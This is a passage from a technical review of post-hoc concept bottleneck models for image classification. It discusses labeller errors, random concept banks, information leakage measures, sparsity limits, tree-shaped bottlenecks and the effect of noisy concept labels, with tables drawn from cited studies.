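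Strictly speaking, random flips do not satisfy the condition. The average product is (−0.05, 0), because flipping a boat image's label can only change it to non-boat. This error lies along the boat direction, so it shortens the vector without changing its direction. The Elements results are consistent with this, since the fixed rule was still 98% accurate with 25% random noise in the labels.

### Measuring systematic errors

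To measure how systematic a labeller's errors are, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlated its errors on each concept with each entry of the embedding. On Elements, the average absolute correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. All three labellers' errors also correlated significantly with the embeddings on photographs of birds, where the test covered 50 concepts. When they flipped 40% of the true labels at random, the number of significant correlations was no higher than chance would produce.

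They conclude from the average correlation that Grounding DINO is the preferable labeller. But the fixed rule was only 4% accurate with the bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels, compared with 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. The ranking by usable concepts is therefore the reverse of the ranking by average correlation.

One reason is that a correlation ignores the size of the errors. The gradient depends on the average product of error and embedding, which is large only if the errors are both frequent and systematic. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that both error size and correlation matter, but this ranking uses only the correlation. Averaging over concepts also hides failures on individual concepts. The three averages differ very little, and the Grounding DINO bottleneck was trained with a different method from the other two.

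Unlike the divergence, the errors can only be computed from true concept labels, so a builder who wants to check a labeller has to label at least a sample of images by hand.

### Rare concepts make labellers look accurate

Grounding DINO labelled "blue" and "triangle" perfectly on Elements but often failed to detect the other concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect this is because it learned from natural photographs rather than geometric shapes on a white background.

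Such misses barely lower the average accuracy. If all 36 classes are equally common, a labeller that recognises only "blue" and "triangle" and marks the other eight concepts as absent still gets 76% of its labels right.

The same problem affects common benchmarks. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of concept labels that are positive in four datasets: 22% in CelebA, 20% in the bird dataset, 14% in Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes with one object) and 12% in Derma (skin-lesion images). A labeller that always answers "absent" would therefore be 78% to 88% accurate.

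Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of a labeller's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that it labels "present". The labeller that always outputs "absent" has a recall of zero. Another option is AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank images with the concept above images without it, and does not depend on how common the concept is.

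### Machine labels compared with human labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares machine labels with the human or built-in labels of three datasets. All labellers received the same list of concepts, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the result. The table gives average precision and recall. CLIP produces similarities instead of yes-or-no answers, so its labels for each concept come from a logistic regression trained on its embeddings.

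| Labeller | Shapes3d, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | Birds, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labellers did worst on Shapes3d, although its concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. The study suggests that the artificial images are too unlike the labellers' training data, and Schmalwasser and colleagues give the same explanation for Elements. Results on synthetic images may therefore underestimate how good machine labels are on photographs.

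The best labeller reached only about 0.7 on both measures even on CelebA, which consists of photographs. Not every disagreement is a machine error, though, because people also disagree about some CelebA concepts, such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young".

The high scores on birds are less impressive than they look, because LLaVA's prompt named the species and the usual reference labels are the same for every bird of a species. If Grounding DINO searched each image only for the concepts of the species shown, as in the method of Srivastava and colleagues, its high precision would be almost guaranteed.

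Bottlenecks trained on machine labels often predicted the class well even when their concepts were poor. On CelebA, every model predicted the celebrity's gender with an F1 score of at least 0.95, but the machine-labelled models had much worse concept scores than a model trained on human labels. The human-labelled model's backbone was also trained, so that model is not post-hoc and the labels are not the only difference.

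### What a detector gets wrong on photographs

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors of another object detector, OWLv2, more closely. The model uses frozen CLIP encoders and, for ImageNet, 4,751 concepts. As in VLG-CBM, concepts not listed for an image's class get the label 0 without a search.

People then checked 453 image-concept pairs. They found the concept in 90.7% of the sampled pairs that OWLv2 had labelled positive. But they also found it in 72.9% of the sampled pairs where the detector had never searched for the concept and the model gave it a high score. This second figure does not apply to all zeros, since the sample included only concepts that the model scored highly, but it does show that many zeros are wrong. These errors are systematic, because the image's class determines which concepts the detector skips.

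Shi and colleagues also trained a version that ignores concepts the detector did not search for, instead of labelling them 0. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (81.4% compared with 81.9%), but an average of 106 more of the skipped concepts per image scored above 0.5. Shi and colleagues recommend treating skipped concepts as unknown, although nobody checked how many of these higher-scoring ones were really present.

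In another test, they used captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, to write 236 pairs of phrases that name the same objects but describe different events. One pair was "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". OWLv2 accepted 99.6% of the correct phrases, but also 97.0% of the wrong ones. It apparently responded to the dog and the frisbee but not to what the dog was doing, much like the labeller that mistakes water for a boat.

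GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images, accepted 89.4% of the correct phrases and 19.5% of the wrong ones. It had helped to write the phrases, which may have given it an advantage. Still, the choice of labeller clearly matters for concepts that describe an activity or a relation.

### Using a few human labels instead

VH-CBM, a method by Debole and colleagues, combines a small number of human labels with a frozen image model. It discards the machine labels instead of correcting them one by one, and keeps only the embeddings. Debole and colleagues assume that images with similar embeddings usually show similar concepts, even if the model labels them wrongly.

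A Gaussian process then predicts the concepts of each new image from the labelled ones. It gives more weight to labelled images that are close by in embedding space, with a similarity proportional to

exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖² / 2ρ²)

where *z* and *z*′ are two embeddings and ρ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. It also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high for images far from any labelled ones. The concept scores are no longer linear in the embedding, so VH-CBM is a post-hoc bottleneck without concept vectors. A linear readout, fitted on the whole training set, predicts the class from the scores.

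The experiment began with 40 randomly chosen images, labelled for all concepts. Each of five further rounds added as many labels as 60 complete images would need, selecting the concepts with the least certain predictions. For CelebA, which has 39 concepts, each round drew 95 images and used 2,340 of their 3,705 possible labels. After the last round, the labels were equivalent to 340 fully labelled images.

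The table shows how well the concept predictions matched the reference labels, measured by macro F1. This averages the F1 scores for "present" and "absent", so always answering "absent" gives just under 0.5. The model in the last column is not post-hoc, because its backbone was trained on concept labels for every training image.

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | VH-CBM on CLIP | VH-CBM on DINOv3 | All labels, trained backbone |
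|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

VH-CBM beat both machine-labelled models on every dataset. The gain was most striking on Shapes3d, where CLIP's labels were poor. CLIP's embeddings evidently still encoded the colours and shapes, and 340 labelled images were enough to find them.

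The results on birds and skin lesions need more caution. If all birds of a species share the same labels, labelling one bird labels the whole species, so 340 random images would provide labels for about four fifths of the 200 species. In Derma, the "concepts" are seven types of lesion, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Lesion types are diagnoses, not visible signs such as a blue-whitish veil, so the result gives little evidence about whether the method can learn such signs.

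Most of the improvement seems to come from the human labels rather than the Gaussian process. Debole and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the same embeddings, using human labels chosen at random. With DINOv3, the probes did about as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and Derma. When VH-CBM's labels were also chosen at random, it beat the linear probes in only four of eight comparisons. A builder who wants to keep a linear model and its concept vectors can therefore get much of the benefit by labelling a few hundred of the task's own images.

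The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration. If a model is well calibrated, concepts to which it gives a probability of 80% are present about 80% of the time. On a measure where 0 is perfect, VH-CBM on CLIP scored 0.04 on CelebA and 0.02 on the birds, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for linear probes. Calibration matters to a doctor who reads the concept scores directly.

There are few images, but each one needs a label for every concept. For the 112 bird concepts, 340 images require about 38,000 labels, more than three times as many as a PCBM needs with 100 examples per concept.

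## Can meaningless concepts give accurate predictions?

Meaningless concepts can give accurate predictions. Schmalwasser and colleagues built concept banks from random vectors, drawing each entry from a normal distribution and scaling each vector to length one. They then trained only the readout. On CIFAR-100, with a frozen CLIP backbone, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier without a bottleneck as the number of random vectors increased. Banks of the same size with real concepts, from sources such as Broden and ConceptNet, were only marginally more accurate.

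*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) reports a similar comparison. Wang and Paschke drew phrases at random from an English dictionary and used their CLIP text vectors as the concept bank. The backbone was a frozen CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings, and the readouts had no sparsity penalty. The PCBM in the table takes its concepts from ConceptNet, while LaBo selects from concepts that a language model wrote for the task. All figures are accuracies in percent.

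| Dataset | Concepts in each bank | Random phrases | PCBM | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20 | 91.15 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50 | 68.98 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.78 | 71.07 | 69.86 | 75.25 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.15 | – | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| Birds | 400 | 52.23 | – | 65.13 | 71.68 |

On CIFAR-100, replacing random phrases with ConceptNet's terms raised accuracy by half a percentage point. But on bird images, LaBo's descriptions beat random phrases by 13 points, probably because random phrases point in few of the directions that distinguish one bird species from another. Vectors of random numbers are a cleaner test than random phrases, which can still carry some useful meaning. For example, a phrase about harbours could help to recognise ships.

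### Why random vectors work

A refitted readout can match any linear probe once the concept vectors span the embedding space. Srivastava and colleagues worked out how close random vectors come when there are too few to span it.

Let *w* be the weight vector of any linear classifier on the embedding, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the variance along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Now draw *k* concept vectors with independent standard normal entries, and give their scores the best possible linear readout. If the embeddings vary at least a little in every direction, the expected squared difference between the classifier's output and the readout's output is at most

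λ_max (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖²

for *k* < *d*, and zero once *k* reaches *d*.

The proof has four steps.

1. A readout with weights *v* on the bank *C* has the class direction *Cᵀv*. Its constant can remove any average difference from the original classifier, which leaves the error (*w* − *Cᵀv*)ᵀΣ(*w* − *Cᵀv*).
2. No direction has a variance above λ_max, so this error is at most λ_max‖*w* − *Cᵀv*‖².
3. With the best *v*, ‖*w* − *Cᵀv*‖ is the distance from *w* to the span of the concept vectors.
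4. Normally distributed vectors favour no direction, so their span is a random *k*-dimensional slice of the space. On average, such a slice captures a share *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w* and misses the remaining 1 − *k*/*d*.

For embeddings with 512 entries, at most 78% of λ_max‖*w*‖² remains with 112 random vectors, 50% with 256, 22% with 400 and 0% with 512.

The bound can be far higher than the expected error. Suppose the embedding has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, and *w* = (1, 1). The classifier's output then has a variance of 101. The bound for a single random concept is 100 × ½ × 2 = 100, which would make the concept almost useless if it were the actual error. The expected error is only 10, because a concept in nearly any direction depends mostly on the first entry, which accounts for almost all the variation.

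A readout can also predict the right class without matching the logits exactly. In Wang and Paschke's tests, 64 random phrases were enough for about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the factor 1 − *k*/*d* is still 0.875 when *k* = 64.

### Fewer random vectors than dimensions

Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the result to embeddings that do not use all *d* dimensions. Suppose that every embedding lies in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions. Then *z* = *Ua*, where the *m* columns of *U* are perpendicular vectors of length one and *a* holds the *m* coordinates of the image. The scores from a random bank *C* are

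*s* = *Cz* = (*CU*)*a*

If the bank has at least *m* random vectors, the columns of *CU* are linearly independent with probability one. The equation can then be solved for *a* with the pseudoinverse of *CU*, which gives back the whole embedding:

*z* = *U*(*CU*)⁺*s*, where (*CU*)⁺ = ((*CU*)ᵀ*CU*)⁻¹(*CU*)ᵀ

If the original classifier has the weight matrix *W*₀, a readout with the weights *W*₀*U*(*CU*)⁺ therefore reproduces its logits for every image.

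For example, suppose that all embeddings have the form (*p*, *q*, *p* + *q*), so they have three entries but span only two dimensions. Two arbitrary concept vectors, (2, −1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), give a lesion with the embedding (3, 1, 4) the scores 9 and 5. For embeddings of this form, the first score is always 3*p* and the second is *p* + 2*q*, so *p* = 9/3 = 3 and *q* = (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The two scores therefore determine the embedding completely, although neither vector represents a meaningful concept.

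Real embeddings lie only roughly in a smaller space, and that space may be curved. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem for smooth curved surfaces with *m* dimensions, which shows that the number of random vectors needed to roughly preserve distances grows in proportion to *m* but only logarithmically with *d*. Recovering the embeddings from their scores on these vectors may require a nonlinear map if the space is curved. In their experiments, though, a linear map became steadily more accurate as the bank of random vectors grew.

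### Information leakage

Random banks are an extreme case of information leakage, in which the readout uses information in the concept scores that the true concepts do not contain. A milder case could arise in the skin model if lesions with a blue-whitish veil scored 0.9 when malignant and 0.7 when benign. A doctor would read both scores as "veil present", but the readout could use the difference to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones.

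Two papers from 2021 described the problem in models trained end to end. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei and colleagues, showed, according to Saralajew and colleagues, that graded scores can carry information about the class that yes-or-no concepts cannot. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, by Margeloiu and colleagues, reported that jointly trained models encode information about the target beyond the concepts. Its heat maps for concepts such as leg colour covered the whole bird. In 2023, Yan and colleagues found that randomly selected concepts could approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the number of concepts grew, which prompted Srivastava and colleagues to look for a proof.

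*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the harm. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If training pushes signs of spread into the grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the model's evidence about spread.

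Saralajew and colleagues do not regard all leakage as a defect, since a model with an incomplete concept list may need extra information to be accurate. They argue that researchers should find out where that information comes from before crediting the concepts for the accuracy.

Leakage differs from unfaithful scores because it depends on how the readout uses the scores. The Elements tests of Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that either can occur without the other. Measures of leakage can also disagree. In these tests, the measure described earlier was higher for the faithful vectors than for the out-of-domain ones, but one based on mutual information was slightly lower (0.0040 compared with 0.0048).

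### Limiting the number of concepts per class

The theorem suggests a remedy, because random vectors need to be numerous. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero readout weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero entries in *W*) / *M*

where *M* is the number of classes. This is a stricter count than the number of contributing concepts (NCC) that De Santis and colleagues use, which ignores concepts that contribute very little. To reach a target such as five, Srivastava and colleagues start with a very strong sparsity penalty and relax it step by step. They take the readout closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the count is exact.

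The table gives accuracies in percent at an NEC of five. All backbones are frozen. The readout can select from the 512 to 4,096 vectors in each random bank.

| Backbone and dataset | Random bank | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CLIP, birds | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
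| ResNet50, ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| ResNet18, birds | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

In the first five rows, the limit clearly separates random banks from the others. In the last row it fails, since the random bank beats Label-free CBM by 15 percentage points. The ResNet18 in that row had been trained to recognise the same bird species, so its embeddings were already arranged by species. The readout could also select the few most useful of 512 random directions for each species. The theorem applies to vectors drawn without such selection, and five selected vectors can do much better than it predicts for five random ones.

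The limit also does not rule out scores that encode the class itself. If each species had a "concept" that detected that species, one concept per class would be enough for perfect accuracy. VLG-CBM may have this problem because its detector's labels depend partly on the class. Its high accuracy at an NEC of five could come from good concepts or from class information in the labels.

The limit reduces accuracy more for some models than for others. With the ResNet18, VLG-CBM's accuracy on the birds at an NEC of 5 was less than one percentage point below the original network's 76.70%. Label-free CBM reached 53.51% at an NEC of 5 but averaged 69.11% over limits from 5 to 30.

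The five largest weights of an unrestricted readout are often not enough to reproduce its prediction, so showing them to a user is no substitute for the limit. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class, the prediction changed for 49% of the bird images with Label-free CBM and for 81% with LaBo. It changed for 0.12% with VLG-CBM, which had been trained with the limit.

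### Yes-or-no concepts

Another remedy is to round each concept score to "present" or "absent" before it reaches the readout. The malignant and benign lesions with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would then both be marked "present". Researchers call concepts with rounded scores hard and those with graded scores soft.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares soft and hard models. Park's own model also uses hard concepts, but first estimates which typical combination of concepts an image shows, such as black wings with a black body. The models in the first three rows of the table were trained end to end. Those in the last two rows use a frozen CLIP encoder as the backbone, and CLIP supplied their concept labels. In those rows, the soft model is Label-free CBM, and the hard models have an extra nonlinear layer. All figures are accuracies in percent.

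| Dataset | Backbone | Soft concepts | Hard concepts | Hard concepts with typical combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained end to end | 67.5 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained end to end | 69.6 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Trained end to end | 39.3 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen CLIP | 86.7 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Frozen CLIP | 64.8 | 62.0 | 65.5 |

Hard concepts reduced accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points, and Park's model more than made up for the loss. Because of the extra layer, the comparison on frozen CLIP does not isolate the effect of rounding.

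Rounding does not stop leakage completely. Eight yes-or-no concepts can form 256 combinations, more than the number of species in the bird dataset, and the usual models have 112 concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores of a jointly trained bottleneck. When the bottleneck had learned from species-wide labels, the probes reached 69.0% accuracy on the original scores and 68.5% on the rounded ones. Rounding had a larger effect with labels for individual images, lowering the probe's accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%.

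Rounded scores from random vectors would also leak information. Each score passed to the readout indicates which side of a random plane the embedding lies on, and many such scores together locate the embedding fairly well.

### Bottlenecks shaped like a tree

An ordinary readout can use every concept for every decision. Wang and Paschke instead split the decision into steps, each with its own short list of concepts. Their Concept Flow Model might first separate animals from vehicles, then domesticated animals from wild ones, and finally cats from dogs.

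To build the tree, the method averages the frozen CLIP embeddings of each class and repeatedly merges the most similar classes or groups. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and a sparse classifier selects the most useful ones at each branching point. The model computes scores for the selected concepts and turns them into a probability for each branch. It then multiplies the probabilities along the path to a class, and multiplies the result by a learned correction for that class.

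The tree should make random concepts less useful. A flat bottleneck needs on the order of *d* random concepts to keep the classes separable. Wang and Paschke argue that a tree with *m* branching points needs on the order of *md*, because each branching point is a separate classification problem with its own concepts.

The table compares a tree with four branching points to a flat bottleneck of the same total size. Both models draw on the same candidate concepts. For the meaningful concepts, the flat model is LaBo. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing the flat bottleneck with the tree.

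| Dataset | NEC, flat | NEC, tree | Change with meaningful concepts | Change with random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58 | 7 | +0.7 | −12.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 184 | 55 | +1.3 | −6.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 369 | 92 | +0.9 | −3.9 |
| UCF-101 | 191 | 46 | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Birds | 358 | 109 | +0.6 | −5.2 |

The tree is therefore no less accurate than a flat bottleneck, though it remains 3 to 10 points below the linear probe. It reduces the accuracy that random concepts give, but with random phrases it still predicts the correct CIFAR-100 class 62% of the time.

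The protection seems to come from the small number of concepts at each branching point. When Wang and Paschke gave each of the four points as many random phrases as the whole flat bottleneck had, the tree's accuracy closely followed the flat model's. A stronger sparsity penalty on the flat model also generally reduced its accuracy with random phrases. The tree also keeps unrelated concepts apart. In one example, the flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to recognise a cat, whereas the tree kept these concepts in its vehicle branch.

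Deeper trees leave fewer concepts for each step and become less accurate. The tree also does not make the scores faithful. For example, the explanation for one kingfisher included "orange streaks", but the bird in the photograph had none.

### Measuring leakage with mutual information

Mutual information, I(*a*; *b*), measures how much knowing *a* reduces the uncertainty about *b*. The entropy H(*b*) is the uncertainty to begin with. Parisini and colleagues use these quantities to compare each concept score *s*ᵢ with the true concept *t*ᵢ. Their concepts-task leakage score for class *y* is

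CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(*s*ᵢ; *y*) − I(*t*ᵢ; *y*)] / H(*y*))

Leakage is zero if the score provides no more information about the class than the true concept does. Suppose the class is positive whenever at least one of two concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The class has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the first concept provides 0.31 bits of information about it, or 38%. If the score for that concept reveals the class completely, its leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

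A second measure, interconcept leakage, does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(*s*ᵢ; *s*ⱼ)/√(H(*s*ᵢ)H(*s*ⱼ)) − I(*t*ᵢ; *t*ⱼ)/√(H(*t*ᵢ)H(*t*ⱼ)))

This measure is positive if the score for one concept gives more information about the score for another than the true concepts give about each other. Parisini and colleagues average both measures over the concepts.

Parisini and colleagues tested the two leakage measures mostly on models trained end to end. Two models for pictures of simple 3D shapes both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy. When all predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model still did as well as a readout trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model was leakier by both measures. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from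 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84.

Both measures need true concept labels, so any flaws in those labels affect the results. With the species-wide bird labels, a model could guess the species, look up its concepts and get a leakage score of zero. The measures can also miss information that is spread over several concept scores. In the example with two nearly parallel pigment-network vectors, each score alone gives little information about the diagnosis, but the difference between them determines it.

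A drop in accuracy after users correct concepts is a cruder sign of leakage. Park observed one in Label-free CBM, a post-hoc model. On CIFAR-10 with a frozen CLIP backbone, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after Park replaced 50 of its 143 concept scores with values for the reference labels. An ordinary hard-concept model improved from 86.8% to 89.3%. Leakage may not be the only cause of the drop. Label-free CBM has no natural values for "present" and "absent", so the replacements may be on the wrong scale for its readout.

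### Tracing the extra accuracy on birds

In their October 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the accuracy that the bird annotations cannot explain. They first checked whether two models, both trained end to end on species-wide labels, use the concept scores at all when making predictions. One was a jointly trained bottleneck, and the other was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a whole vector and passes those vectors to the readout.

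A linear probe on the concept scores of the joint bottleneck identified 69.0% of the species correctly, compared with 72.6% for the model itself. For the concept embedding model, the figures were 69.7% and 76.9%. With labels for individual images, the gap between the probe and the embedding model grew to 15 percentage points. A probe on the model's internal vectors closed this gap, so the vectors contained information that was missing from the scores a user sees.

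Most of the accuracy still came through the scores, so Saralajew and colleagues next asked how information about the species gets into them. They trained models in which each concept score depends on only a small patch of the image, and again measured how well a linear probe could predict the species. Unlike a typical post-hoc model, these models learned from concept labels for all training images.

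| What each score can depend on | Trained to predict | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

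Restricting the scores to patches of 33 × 33 pixels reduced species accuracy by 29 points, bringing the probe's accuracy close to the 37.5% achievable with the true annotations. Also training on the species restored 12 points but made the concepts much less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the backbone may alter more than the visible area, so the drop is not an exact measure of leakage. Small patches also hide legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing.

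A model that uses small patches can still predict a concept from the wrong patch. In the model with 33 × 33 patches, the strongest response to head concepts was close to the head 80% of the time, but the strongest response to body concepts was close to the body only 18% of the time. The model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, where the species is easiest to recognise. Training on labels for individual images raised the figure for body concepts to 46%.

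Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Someone reading the score for a wing pattern could therefore hardly tell that the wing was no longer visible.

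## How much accuracy is lost when concept labels are wrong?

Wrong concept labels can make a bottleneck model misclassify most inputs even when most of its concept scores stay right. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label in the bird dataset with 40% probability, and the share of birds that their model named correctly fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. Yet 25% random noise did almost no harm in the Elements test. The two experiments differ in several ways, including that Park and colleagues trained the whole network instead of freezing the backbone.

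### The noise experiment

Park and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, to predict concepts and added a linear readout, so none of their models is post-hoc. They used the birds dataset, with 112 species-wide concepts, and AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. They chose whether to flip each concept label independently of the others. In the main experiments they used the independent scheme, so the readout learned from the same faulty labels as the network. All figures are accuracies in percent.

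| Labels flipped | Bird concepts | Bird species | Animal concepts | Animal class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 41.9 |

On the birds, accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points at 10% noise. On the animals, it fell by only 9.4 points at 30% noise, then by another 35 points at 40%. Park and colleagues also changed class labels at random, and found that wrong concept labels alone lowered accuracy nearly as much as wrong concept and class labels together.

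Noise of 10% to 20% is plausible. The species-wide bird labels disagree with the original annotations of individual images on about 18% of pairs, although those disagreements are not random.

### From wrong concepts to wrong birds

With 112 concepts, an accuracy of 96.5% means about four errors per image, and 85.4% means about sixteen. If the errors were independent, all 112 concepts would be right for less than 2% of images even without noise. The clean model still classifies 74% of the birds correctly, so the linear rule must tolerate some concept errors.

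The model should tolerate even sixteen wrong concepts if the errors were spread evenly. If two species differ in 20 equally weighted concepts, the model has to get at least ten of them wrong to confuse the two. At an error rate of 14.6% per concept, this happens about once in 5,000 images. For two species that differ in only six concepts, three or more errors occur about 4% of the time. Evenly spread errors could not bring accuracy down to 4%, so the errors must fall on the concepts that matter most, or the readout must be damaged as well.

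For the animal images, the number of concept errors is a poor predictor of class accuracy. Without label noise, the model makes about 18 concept errors per image and gets the class right 86% of the time. At 40% noise, it makes about 21 errors per image, and its accuracy is halved.

Concept accuracy also overstates how well a model recognizes concepts, since a model that marked every bird concept "absent" would score about 80%, with 22 errors per image. The noisy model makes 16 errors per image, which is closer to that baseline than to the clean model's error count.

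*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a test that adds errors after training by pushing up to half of the concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5. A readout that compares the whole list of scores with a typical list for each class lost less accuracy than a linear one. The suggested reason is that a weighted sum amplifies errors in concepts with large weights, while comparing whole lists spreads the influence more evenly across concepts.

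### Susceptible concepts

Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if noise lowers its accuracy by more than the average drop across all 112 concepts. About 23% of the concepts, or roughly 26, are susceptible. At 40% noise, the model's accuracy is 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. By these figures, about 15 of the 16 errors per image are on susceptible concepts.

Park and colleagues think that these concepts are probably more ambiguous, but ambiguity alone would push the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions towards 50%, and 39.6% is below that. The susceptible concepts may instead be mainly the features that a species has. This explanation fits the numbers better, though nobody has tested it. Park and colleagues rank susceptible concepts separately for each species, and a typical species has about 22 of the 112 features. A model that has learned little from its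 noisy labels and mostly answers "absent" would be right about nearly all the features a species lacks and wrong about most of those it has. Recall and precision for each concept would show whether this explanation is correct.

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random label flips and found similar susceptible concepts each time. The weakness therefore comes from the concepts or the training rather than from which labels were flipped.

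For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the readout all belong to the susceptible set. If a concept's weight were unrelated to its susceptibility, this would happen for fewer than one species in a thousand.

### Damage to the readout

Noise also changes the weights. For Le Conte's sparrow, the clean readout relies on features such as white upperparts and a grey back. At 20% noise, the order of the most important concepts is largely the same. At 40%, the grey back has almost no weight, and irrelevant concepts have gained large weights. Park and colleagues found the same pattern for Brewer's blackbird.

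The change comes so late because each species has many training images. The usual split, as given in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), leaves 4,796 bird images for training, or about 24 per species. At 20% noise, a feature that a species has is labelled "present" in about 19 of its 24 images, and a feature that it lacks in about 5, so the majority of the labels is almost never wrong. At 40% noise, the expected counts are about 14 and 10, and the majority is wrong for roughly one concept in nine, which teaches the readout a wrong description of the species.

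Replacing all 112 predicted concepts with the true ones by hand separates this damage from the errors in the scores, because only the readout can then cause mistakes. The table shows the results for the birds, in percent, when the readout learns from the labels and when it learns from the network's own concept scores, as in the sequential scheme. Both readouts use the same network.

| Labels flipped | Readout fitted to labels | Same readout, all concepts corrected | Readout refitted to scores |
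|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3 | 99.8 | – |
| 10% | 57.7 | 98.4 | 66.6 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 95.7 | 59.3 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 89.4 | 47.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 53.1 | 6.1 |

(True concepts identify nearly every bird here because the labels are species-wide.)

Up to 30% label noise, the readout's weights are still good, and most of the loss comes from errors in the concept scores. Refitting the readout on those scores can compensate for some of the errors, which doubles accuracy at 30% noise. At 40%, refitting no longer helps, and even if someone corrects every concept score by hand, the model is less accurate than a model trained on clean labels is without any corrections.

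A more flexible readout does not recover the lost accuracy. When Park and colleagues replaced the linear readout with a two-layer network, accuracy at 20% noise fell from 50.3% to 47.4%.

### Better accuracy with worse concepts

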